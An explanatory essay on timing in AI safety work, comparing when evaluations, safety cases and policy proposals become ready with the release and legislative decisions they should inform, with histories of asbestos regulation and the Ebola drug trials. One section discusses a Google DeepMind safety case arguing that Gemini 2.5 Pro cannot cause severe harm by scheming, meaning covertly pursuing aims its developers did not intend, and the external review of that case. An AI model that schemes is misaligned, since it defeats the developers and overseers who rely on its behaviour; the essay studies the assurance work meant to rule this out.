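# AI safety work that arrives too late for the decision it was meant to inform

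## What it means for safety work to be late

AI safety work is the testing, research and rule-writing meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it is intended for people with a decision to make, such as a company board deciding whether to release a model or a legislature deciding what to require of AI companies. Sometimes the work reaches them after they have decided. An outside team may finish testing a model a month after its public release, or a committee may agree on a technical standard after the law that refers to it has taken effect. People call such work too late, but they often say the same of work that arrived in time and made no difference. Using the term more strictly requires naming the decision and comparing its date with the date the work arrived.

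### Who decides, and on what evidence

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, make most of the decisions about them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. OpenAI explained when it announced that version that the advisory group works from written reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The board committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Some of this may change, as Axios (2026) reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging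 Face* that the company was rewriting the framework. At Google DeepMind, an internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed test data on Gemini 2.5 Pro and "made release decisions", according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

The decision to train a model comes before the decision to release it, and formal safety evidence for training is a recent idea. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The head of research or a vice-president, the safety lead and the chief scientist are to review the documents, and each of them can veto the run, 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Between training and release,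 a company also decides whether to let its own staff use the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know far less about how companies make this decision, although the most advanced systems often go into internal use first.

Governments decide what the companies must do. OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act among the requirements it is adapting to. In September 2026, OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A policy window, a term from political science, is a short period when a problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide, so that policy can change.

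Several kinds of safety work inform these decisions. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Under the company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, evaluations typically take place during training, before release and after it. Evaluators from outside the company depend on their access window, the time they have with a model before its release. The developer then reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, which some companies call a model card. A risk report is a broader document in which a developer argues how much danger its models pose as of a stated date. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August 2026 and concluded from it that it did not need to pause work on its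 most capable models if it kept to the safeguards described there. A safety case is narrower. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable.

Besides findings, safety work produces standards and techniques. A standard gives companies and regulators a shared definition of adequate care, and in European law a harmonised standard also gives firms that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. Techniques, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring its use, give a committee facing a risky model an option besides releasing it or holding it back. The committee can add a safeguard, measure the risk again and then decide, a loop that Ziosi and colleagues describe as normal practice in risk management.

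### Dates

Safety work is late if its ready date falls after the decision date for the decision its makers meant it to inform. The decision date is the last day on which new findings could still change the decision. The ready date is the first day on which the people deciding can use the work, which may be later than the day its makers finish it. Lead time runs from the start of the work to its ready date, so the latest day work can start and still be on time is the decision date minus the lead time.

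Suppose a company plans to release a model on 30 June. Its release committee votes on 20 June and will consider new findings until then. After the vote, the company signs contracts with customers, and nobody will reopen the question. The decision date is therefore 20 June, ten days before the release.

| Work | Started | Finished | Ready date | Lead time | Against 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
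| In-house test of hacking skill | 1 April | 6 June | 10 June | 70 days | 10 days to spare |
| Outside team's test of hacking skill | 1 May | 17 June | 25 June | 55 days | 5 days late |
| New tool for monitoring misuse | 1 June | 8 August | 15 August | 75 days | 56 days late |

The outside team finishes on 17 June, three days before the vote. But the committee may not rely on the result until company staff have checked one odd score and removed details that could help an attacker. This takes until 25 June, so the committee cannot use the result when it votes. Someone who knew only when the team finished and that the model came out on 30 June would think the team had almost two weeks to spare. For the result to be ready in time, the team would have had to start by 26 April, or someone would have had to shorten the checking. More staff might have helped shorten it, but only to a limited extent,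 because some steps must wait for others. The serial depth of the work is the number of research steps that must follow one another and that extra people cannot speed up. Another way to be in time is pre-positioned work, which means protocols, drafts or tools completed before the event that will call for them.

Decision dates are rarely public, but release dates nearly always are. A company has to decide on a release before it happens, so work that was ready only after the release must have been late for that decision. Work that was ready before the release may still have been late, as the outside team's five days show.

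A publication date can make safety work look later than it was, because the people deciding may have had the results long before the public did. Google introduced an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 (Kavukcuoglu, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the model was out without a model card, in apparent breach of Google's public commitments. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. The card was late for customers and researchers who wanted to judge the model's safety before using it on launch day. It does not give the dates of the tests behind it, so readers can't tell from it whether those tests were also late for Google's own council.

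### Late, ignored, wrong or unattached

Suppose the invented committee reads the in-house test on 10 June, sees that the model is good at hacking, and releases it anyway. The test was not late, even though it failed to prevent the release. One can distinguish such a case from late work by asking whether the same result would have changed the decision if it had arrived earlier.

Work is late in the full sense if its earlier arrival would have changed the decision. The committee, for example, would have held the model back if it had seen the outside team's result on 19 June. Ignored work does not meet this test, because the deciders already had the result and more time would have added nothing. ("Ignored" is a little unfair to some committees, which read a finding with care and judge that other considerations outweigh it.) Wrong work would have done no good at any date, and if the deciders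 had believed it sooner, it would have misled them sooner. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a mild example. In May 2025 the company corrected its published results on the model's skill at machine-learning research, after recalculating them with METR's method. The corrected card still concluded that the model stayed below the danger level. Publishing the first figures earlier would not have fixed the error in the calculation. Some work is unattached, meaning that nobody meant it to inform a particular decision. It has no decision date, so it cannot be late. A great deal of good research is of this sort.

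If an evaluation arrives late and finds nothing alarming, an earlier copy would not have stopped the release. The test should instead be what the decision-makers would have done if the evaluation had arrived in time and found the danger it was designed to detect. Work can also arrive after the decision and still fail the test, because the decision-makers would have overruled it anyway. In that case, a faster team would not have changed the decision.

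Whether an earlier result would have changed a decision is always an inference, because nobody can observe the decision that would have followed. The inference is strongest where decision-makers had committed in advance to act on such a result, or where they changed course when a comparable finding reached them in time. OpenAI's response to tests of Astra, an unreleased model, is an example of both. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, and in August 2026 the company reported its first pause over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and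 kept its largest planned run on hold. The tests were not the only reason, because OpenAI also cited a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Further evaluations had a clearer effect on Astra's release, and they came in time to inform it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, they had convinced the company by 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold and so needed stronger safeguards before release.

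### Final, reversible and repeated decisions

Missing a deadline matters more when the decision can't be revisited. OpenAI delayed releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep, to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported. Tests finished after such a release can still inform users and other developers, but they are too late to affect the decision to release the model.

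A company that serves a model from its own computers can still add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model after release. Ziosi and colleagues list halting and recall among the steps open to developers who find a risk unacceptable. The company in effect faces a second, later decision about whether to keep the model available, and a result that missed the release may arrive in time for it. That result cannot undo harm done in the meantime, however, and withdrawing a product that people rely on is harder than not launching it.

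Other decisions repeat, as when a company releases several versions of a model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and a preview version, labelled 05-06, in May. It made the model generally available on 17 June, the date given in Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* documentation. Google's testing policy allows results from one model to inform decisions about later ones. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets an alert threshold well below each of them. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. It therefore relied on tests of Gemini 2.0 for confidence about Gemini 2.5, and on tests of the March version for confidence about the May one. The March version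 had crossed the alert threshold in one area of cybersecurity, so Google repeated some of the tests in that area on the May version.

The same work can therefore be late for one decision and early for the next. The monitoring tool in the invented example misses the June vote by eight weeks, but if the committee votes on a successor model on 20 October, the tool is more than two months early for that vote. The share of its value that remains after the June vote is its residual value. Early work can also lose value before the next decision. A test is saturated when the best models pass it so often that it no longer measures them, and the successor may saturate it.

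### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The definitions can be harder to apply to a real document than the invented dates suggest. In May 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case in which they argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A year later six outside reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). They began with the document's purpose, but could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had intended it only as exploratory research.

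The public record left it unclear whether the safety case was meant to inform Google's decision to release the model. Google's model card cited the safety case, and under the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, Google releases a model externally only after assessing it against the critical capability levels and finding the result acceptable. Both facts suggest that the safety case was meant to support the decision. But the version of the framework that the reviewers read, which Google published after the card and the safety case, described its approach to misalignment as exploratory and the relevant levels as illustrative. The reviewers listed fourteen purposes that Google might have had in mind, from supporting a deployment decision to shaping industry norms, pre-empting criticism and heading off regulation. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the reviewers started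 and had the chance to comment on a draft, but the finished review still left the purpose unclear.

Whether the safety case was late depends on which decision it was meant to inform. If Google meant it to support the March release, it was published more than five weeks too late, though the council might have seen the substance earlier. If it was meant to support general availability on 17 June, it was in time. The text itself concerned internal deployment, which has no public launch date to compare against. It also extended its conclusion to immediate successors within four months, so it would be early for those models. If it was a research product, it was not tied to a decision and could not be late. The public documents don't show which of these applies, so its timing should be classified as "unknown". One sentence naming the decision and the people responsible for it would have been enough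 to resolve this, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers of any safety case ask for one at the outset.

Barrett and colleagues published their own review on 27 April 2026, ten months after general availability. That would have been far too late for advice on that release, but they wanted to find out what external review is worth and how to do it well, and the age of the release hardly mattered for that purpose. The time the review took does matter for future releases. Six people each gave about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total, to complete a single round of comment. At that pace, a team that began on the day of the experimental release would have finished about a week after Google made the model generally available, and a team that had to wait for the safety case to appear in May would have finished in August. Barrett and colleagues expect developers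 under commercial pressure to want a quicker review. They leave open whether that is possible, and whether reviewers would have to join while the model is still in development.

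## Policy windows and why proposals must exist before they open

When a company announces a release date, researchers know roughly when they must finish any test meant to inform the release. Legislatures seldom give them such a clear deadline. A problem can go unresolved in a parliament for years, become urgent within a week, and lose attention before the session ends. The best-known account of how this happens is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon, based on 240 interviews and a study of federal health and transport policy.

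### Three streams

Kingdon found that policymaking is messier than the textbook version, in which a government notices a problem, asks for solutions and picks the best one. He built on a 1972 model of decisions in universities, in which problems, solutions and people with decisions to make arise more or less independently and sometimes come together. He distinguished three such streams in national politics, and argued that policy changes markedly only when all three meet.

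The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Very few get it, and the size of a problem is a poor guide to which ones do. An accident or a striking statistic helps. So does a persuasive description, because the same facts can usually be described in more than one way. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) call this ambiguity, and regard much of agenda-setting as a contest between descriptions. The winning description also affects which departments take charge. In an example from *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018), tobacco goes to the health department if ministers see an epidemic, and to the trade and finance departments if they see a valuable commodity.

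In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work on proposals. They suggest an idea, others criticise and amend it, and people who disliked it at first get used to it. Kingdon called this "softening up". The proposals that survive are technically workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who must accept them. In the politics stream, elections, changes of administration, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups create the motive to act.

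Kingdon argued that the streams are joined by policy entrepreneurs, people who spend years promoting a proposal and attach it to a suitable problem when the politics allow. He compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, because nobody can create the opportunity in a system as large as the US federal government. Later studies reviewed by Cairney found that entrepreneurs had more control in smaller settings, such as a Canadian municipality or the office of London's mayor.

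*Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, Commons Library's summary of Kingdon for campaigners, lists several reasons a window can close, including that the problem seems to have been fixed, a crisis passes, a key person leaves, or people feel that the effort is going nowhere. A window can also close because no single alternative emerges, and this is the reason that people who develop proposals can do most about.

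### Why the proposal has to come first

Attention shifts within weeks, but a proposal for major change takes years or decades to win acceptance. Kingdon concluded that when a window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch", which Cairney quotes as the theory's central lesson for researchers. Successful advocates already have a solution and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

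Suppose a policy window stays open for a period W, and a proposal has a lead time L, counted from the first draft to the day enough people accept it for a legislature to use it. If L is longer than W, work that starts when the window opens will be late. To be in time, it must start at least L − W before the opening. If a window lasts six months and the proposal needs three years, someone has to begin two and a half years before the window opens, when no one in power is paying attention yet. Lead time includes persuasion as well as drafting, so engineers could write an excellent licensing scheme in a month and still need years to get enough people to accept it.

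Several things can shorten L. A government can import a scheme that another country has already debated, although it may fit poorly. Most countries signed the same international package of tobacco controls, for example, and many of them barely implemented it. Advocates can also take a proposal to a different institution, where they have fewer people to persuade. In a deep enough crisis, officials who would have needed years of persuading may lose their influence.

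Another exception, which matters a good deal for AI, is that policymakers often adopt a vague commitment during a window. Cairney's example is British "prevention" policy, in which ministers enthusiastically committed to intervening earlier in people's lives without settling what that would involve. Detailed work that arrives after such a commitment is adopted can still inform officials as they decide what it means, provided the commitment lasts until the work is ready.

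### Windows with a date and windows without

Kingdon noted that some windows open on schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, and others open after an event such as an air crash. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 1998) sorts them into four types, which call for different preparation.

| Type | What opens it | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Elections, budgets, scheduled reviews | A calendar, and a start date counted back from the event |
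| Discretionary | A politician takes up an issue of current concern | Contact with the few people likely to do so |
| Spillover | A related issue is already on the agenda | A version of the proposal that fits the other issue |
| Random | Accidents, crises, scandals | Finished work, because there is no date to count back from |

Howlett then looked for each type in Canada. He counted how often parliamentarians mentioned six issues between 1977 and 1992, including acid rain, the constitution and capital punishment. He compared the counts with press coverage, economic and crime data, and the political calendar. Mentions of all six issues rose around the speeches in which the government sets out its programme. Mentions of five also rose with budgets, and total mentions of the six clustered before and after elections. The correlations with speeches and budgets were weak, mostly between 0.1 and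 0.25. Spillover was stronger in one case, with a correlation of 0.52 between mentions of Native affairs and mentions of the constitution. Press coverage clearly led parliamentary attention only on capital punishment, by about two months. He found no evidence of random windows.

That last result deserves some suspicion. Howlett tested whether each series looked like random noise or contained regular cycles, and he found cycles in all of them. But a parliament that sits and rises on a timetable would produce cycles in almost anything its members discuss. The nuclear series also spans the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and a test for regular cycles over sixteen years is badly suited to detecting the effect of a single event. Howlett himself urged caution about results from six issues. His evidence supports planning around the calendar but gives little reason to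 stop preparing for accidents.

### How much of this is established

Kingdon's book is among the most cited in its field, but most publications that cite it don't apply its theory. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon’s Multiple Streams Approach*, drew on a review that began with 1,933 publications citing the theory since 2000. It found 311 that applied the theory, 39 of which stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones also read 41 studies, most of them from a leading scholar's list of work that showed the theory at its best, and found three that tested hypotheses. They think theCause is that the theory is easy to use. A researcher can read a couple of chapters, find three streams in almost any case and publish the result, but other researchers learn little from it.

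The three tests, including Howlett's, give the theory mixed support. A survey on violence prevention in Texas schools found that the same people defined the problems and devised the solutions, so the two streams were not separate there. Cairney and Jones found that the third test's propositions were broad and often specific to its own case. Neither Howlett nor the Texas survey tested the claim that matters most here, that proposals begun after a window opens tend to fail. That claim rests on Kingdon's interviews, many case studies and the fact that attention shifts faster than proposals can be drafted. This evidence reasonably supports a rule of thumb, but it cannot show how often proposals begun late succeed.

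Researchers in the field have since tried to be more systematic. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count 334 further applications between 2014 and 2022 and describe a network of scholars working from shared hypotheses. They also acknowledge that researchers still use the same words for different things.

"Window" is hard to define. A historian can always say that a window was open if a law passed, and that it was closed or too small if the law failed, so Kingdon's theory can explain any outcome afterward without predicting it. It is also hard to tell at the time whether a window is open. In September 2026 Chris Lehane of OpenAI declared the AI policy window open, while Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported on 16 September that the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". They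 could both be right, since getting an issue onto the agenda, the original subject of Kingdon's theory, is easier than getting a bill through. But a researcher deciding whether to put other work aside and write a proposal would have got opposite advice. Researchers can partly address this by defining the window before they know the outcome, using a date such as the first sitting of a new Congress, and recording what they expect to happen in it.

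### Did the AI window open too early?

Few specific proposals for AI policy existed before politicians became interested in AI risk, which happened within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in late 2022. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) applied Kingdon's framework to 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government had collected from 2016 to 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics, but those statements seldom led to specific proposals. Schiff suggests that some solutions were not technically feasible and that others, such as measures against inequality, clashed with American political values.

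In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that this window opened at an unlucky moment, before most of the seriously harmful capabilities existed. Advocates had to justify restrictions by describing future dangers. When some of these dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens, did not appear on schedule, those who had warned of them lost credibility. Bills were unpopular because the costs of regulation would arrive at once and the benefits years later. Campaigns such as the one for California's SB 1047, a safety bill that failed in 2024, also left behind an organised opposition that was ready to mobilise again. Leicht would have preferred advocates to spend the window building expert institutions and to save binding rules until the harms were easier to see.

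The best reply is that advocates do not choose when windows open. Waiting for a better one is sensible only if it will come before the damage is done. Leicht accepts this. His argument assumes that risks grow fairly smoothly, with medium-sized harms along the way to alert people, and he says it is less persuasive if capabilities jump. He also concedes that people who believed this was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. The safety institutes he praises came out of the same early window, so his case is stronger as a criticism of what advocates asked for than of when they asked.

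Later events partly support both sides. Visible harm did revive interest, as Leicht had expected. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September 2026 senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill after a series of cyber incidents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. But by then California and New York had enacted laws on frontier models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which fits poorly with Leicht's doubt that the early campaigns had improved the chances of legislation. We also can't know whether those laws would have come sooner or been stronger without the early campaigns.

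### The NIST guidance and the revoked order

The main US policy from that first window was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Much of it directed agencies to write the details later. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical guidance, 270 days to produce guidelines on safe and secure AI.

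| Date | Days after the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | 0 | Biden signs the order |
| 26 July 2024 | 270 | NIST publishes its final *Generative AI Profile* and a first draft of guidance on misuse |
| 15 January 2025 | 443 | NIST publishes a second draft of the misuse guidance |
| 20 January 2025 | 448 | President Trump revokes the order |
| 15 March 2025 | 502 | Deadline for comments on the second draft |

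The *Generative AI Profile* lists the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content, and suggests actions for managing them. NIST finished it on the last day allowed, almost six months before the order was revoked. The other document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, came from the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, and advised developers of powerful models on how to foresee and measure dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The institute released its second draft five days before the revocation.

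At that pace, the final version could hardly have arrived in time. Comments on the first draft closed on 9 September 2024, and the institute issued the second draft 128 days later. The same interval after 15 March would have put the next version in late July 2025, six months into the new administration. This was a routine window whose possible closing date was known in advance, because the Constitution fixes the day of the inauguration and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order.

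Missing that day mattered less than one might expect, because NIST's guidance was voluntary. Revoking an executive order ends its instructions to agencies but does not withdraw what they have already published. The order's legal duties ended, including the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Three days later, a new order told agencies to review everything done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The *Generative AI Profile* still remained in use. In June 2025, Texas passed an AI law that gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with the latest version of the profile or with another recognised framework. The AI Safety Institute also survived, although the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that month and narrowed its focus to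 security and competitiveness.

Unlike the profile, the misuse guidance was not taken up in statute after the order was revoked, because a legislature can't easily point companies to a draft that is still under revision. Developers could read and use it from July 2024 onwards, so the work was not wasted. Comparing two documents can't show how much of the difference came from one being finished and how much came from their subjects. NIST's broader *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the profile accompanies, was less exposed to the revocation than either document, since Congress had ordered it in a 2020 law and NIST had published it in January 2023, before the executive order.

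### A forecast for 2027

The theory's critics ask for windows to be described in advance, and Leicht did this early in 2026. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) expected deadlock in Congress until the midterm elections of November 2026, because Democrats could probably get any available law on better terms in the next Congress and could campaign on the issue in the meantime. A short window would open once the new Congress had been sworn in, because few members would be content to have done nothing about AI. It would close as the presidential primaries approached, from about late 2027, when candidates would gain more from fighting over AI than from settling it. Leicht repeated the prediction in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, adding that neither party would want to face another election without having acted on AI.

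The obvious objection at the time was that the better deal might come before the elections. An analysis posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pointed out that Republicans could make offers in 2026 that they would refuse once in the minority. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a bipartisan pair in the House proposed a federal framework in June that would override state AI laws for three years. The Senate talks followed in September. But Senator John Kennedy, a Republican with a modest bill to require an AI "kill switch", told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) identified only one measure that Congress might plausibly pass before the vote, a weak one on electricity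 costs.

The first phase went largely as Leicht had predicted, though it tested his prediction harder than he had planned for. The cyber incidents were the kind of shock that is supposed to open a policy window without warning, but the electoral calendar still mattered more. The reason he gave for Democratic patience also held up. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, and they take control in January 2027.

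The second phase has not begun, and its weakest assumption is that the president would probably sign whatever Congress agreed on. Leicht thought so because vetoing a rare consensus would hurt Vice-President Vance's hopes for the presidency. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute after the elections, expects the veto to be the main obstacle to the heavier regulation that many new members want. The two views are compatible if the bill is bipartisan and mild. A strict bill that passed mainly on Democratic votes would not be the consensus Leicht had in mind, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The most likely window is therefore for modest proposals that some Republicans can support.

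Leicht's advice for using the policy window amounts to a spillover strategy. He expects lawmakers to arrive with fixed priorities, such as child safety and jobs, and to reject clever rules for frontier models that get in the way. He therefore advises safety researchers to design the most useful version of what lawmakers already want, for example by responding to worries about children with tests for deception and flattery in chatbots instead of age checks. If the window runs from January to about November 2027, a proposal that needs two years to win acceptance had to be under way by November 2025, since starting in December 2026 would leave it only eleven months.

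## Too early to know, too late to change: the dilemma and its history

Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready before the window opens only works if somebody knows what to propose, and with a new technology nobody may know. Its harms can take years to appear, and by then many people may depend on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). Writers on regulation still use his argument, which implies that better timing would not help, to explain why societies act too late.

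### The dilemma, premise by premise

The first premise, about knowledge, is that early in a technology's life people could change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. The second, about power, is that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", in the book's words. Since any technology is either new or established, control seems to fail in both cases.

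Collingridge used the example of the car, whose design engineers and lawmakers could have altered without much trouble in 1908, though they could not have predicted the air pollution it would cause. By the time the pollution became obvious, whole cities depended on petrol engines. Change gets harder partly because other technologies come to rely on the established one, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political reason, which is that people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and those who benefit from it organise to keep it.

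In terms of dates, Collingridge's premises seem to imply that the decision date always comes before the ready date of the evidence. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the control problem is not really a dilemma, and the premises do leave room for a middle period in which people know enough to act before control becomes too difficult or expensive. The length of that period would depend on how hard people look for evidence, how quickly the technology spreads, and how much evidence they require to justify control, which is a standard somebody has to set.

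The British health economist Martin Buxton remarked in the 1980s that it is always too early to evaluate a new medical technique until, suddenly, it is too late. While surgeons are still improving an operation, they can fairly object that a trial would test an outdated version. Once they have adopted it, they may refuse to withhold it from half their patients for a comparison. The University of Glasgow's *It's always too early until suddenly it's too late* (2018) reports that health economists usually become involved at the final product stage, when agencies that advise health services require an evaluation. It recommends that they start much earlier and continue while hospitals adopt the product. If that advice is sound, there is a right time to evaluate, and people miss it because they plan only one evaluation, at the end.

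The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and major laws take years. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

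This differs from Collingridge's dilemma in two ways. Bengio and colleagues worry about harm done during the wait, whereas Collingridge worried about losing control of the technology. And some of the ignorance Bengio and colleagues describe exists because developers withhold information, not because the technology is new. Developers often don't tell outsiders what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up or how it performed in internal tests. Governments could get this evidence without waiting, by requiring disclosure.

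### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Commercial mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. The government's medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories, sets Deane's report beside the British government's 1998 decision to ban white asbestos. The European Union followed in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to comply.

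Officials received several more warnings within a decade, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of that collection. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said that the nine others in his workroom had all died. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to keep dust down. Nobody checked the story about the nine colleagues, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. The same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and included designs for equipment to capture the dust.

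Officials and insurers judged this evidence differently. British factory officials looked at the question again in 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers. It made some sense for the government to ask for more proof, since acting wrongly would have burdened an industry for nothing, while an insurer that wrongly refused cover lost some premiums. But the government did not then gather that proof. Deane had explained in 1898 that convincing evidence would have to come from comparing death rates, which inspectors lacked the time to do. Gee and Greenberg think that long-term surveys of workers were already possible.

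The government commissioned a proper study only in the late 1920s. Its inspectors, Merewether and Price, examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them. Among those employed for 20 years or more, the share was 66 per cent. Even this was probably too low, because the inspectors examined only people still well enough to work. Their 1930 report arrived in time for the decision it was meant to inform, and Britain acted on it in 1931 by introducing the world's first rules on asbestos dust.

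Ignorance is a weaker excuse for what followed. The 1931 rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process. The authorities brought two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968, and left them largely unchanged until 1969. In 1955 Richard Doll published evidence that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to suppress the result. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that can follow a few months' exposure. Most experts accepted the link by 1964.

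The premise about knowledge therefore holds for the cancers but not for asbestosis. Mesothelioma appears on average 40 years after exposure, so nobody could have measured the full danger in 1931. Slow diseases also cause a recurring difficulty that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". The illnesses doctors see today come from the dust levels of decades ago, and factories have usually become cleaner since, so someone can always argue that present conditions are safe, and nobody can refute this for another 20 to 40 years. Strict dust controls aimed at asbestosis would still have prevented many of the cancers, even before anyone had identified them.

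The premise about power is only partly right here as well. Asbestos did become entrenched, but some American oil refineries were using mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s, and by the 1970s there were substitutes for most uses. Gee and Greenberg attribute the slow spread of substitutes partly to industry cartels and partly to a market price for asbestos that left out the cost of disease. Switching looked expensive because the firms that would have paid for it were not paying for the illness. A Dutch estimate put the number of asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030 at 52,600, and calculated that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of them. The figure comes from a study for Greenpeace, a campaigning organisation, but even a much lower one would mean that acting in 1965 was still worthwhile.

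This history should be generalised with care, because the European Environment Agency was collecting early warnings that turned out to be right. An inspector's report about a dust that proved harmless would have been left out. Gee and Greenberg accept that acting on weaker evidence would sometimes mean restricting something safe. Their case shows that an early warning can be good enough to act on, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

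### The Ebola trials of 2014 to 2016

Scientists had known of the Ebola virus since 1976 and knew it was dangerous, but they didn't know which treatments worked because earlier outbreaks were too small and brief to test any properly. The epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 was far larger, with 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, according to *Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017), the US National Academies' review of the research done during it.

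The Center for Global Development's *Research in the Time of Ebola* (2017) explains why researchers could not get that knowledge in advance. Animal studies are an unreliable guide to the disease, it would be unethical to infect volunteers with something doctors cannot treat, and between outbreaks there are no patients. In an epidemic, the chance to gather evidence therefore shrinks as the number of patients falls, whereas Collingridge assumed that evidence accumulates over time as control is lost.

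Laboratory tests identified the Ebola virus in March 2014, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 8 August. Planning for the drug trials started in September. The Center for Global Development found that none of the trials began before cases had peaked, and that all but one began long afterwards. The National Academies give the enrolment dates and numbers.

| Treatment | Enrolment | Patients | Result |
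|---|---|---|---|
| Favipiravir | December 2014 to April 2015 | 126 | Inconclusive |
| Brincidofovir | January to February 2015 | 4 | Inconclusive; stopped early |
| Plasma from survivors | February to August 2015 | 99 | No significant improvement in survival |
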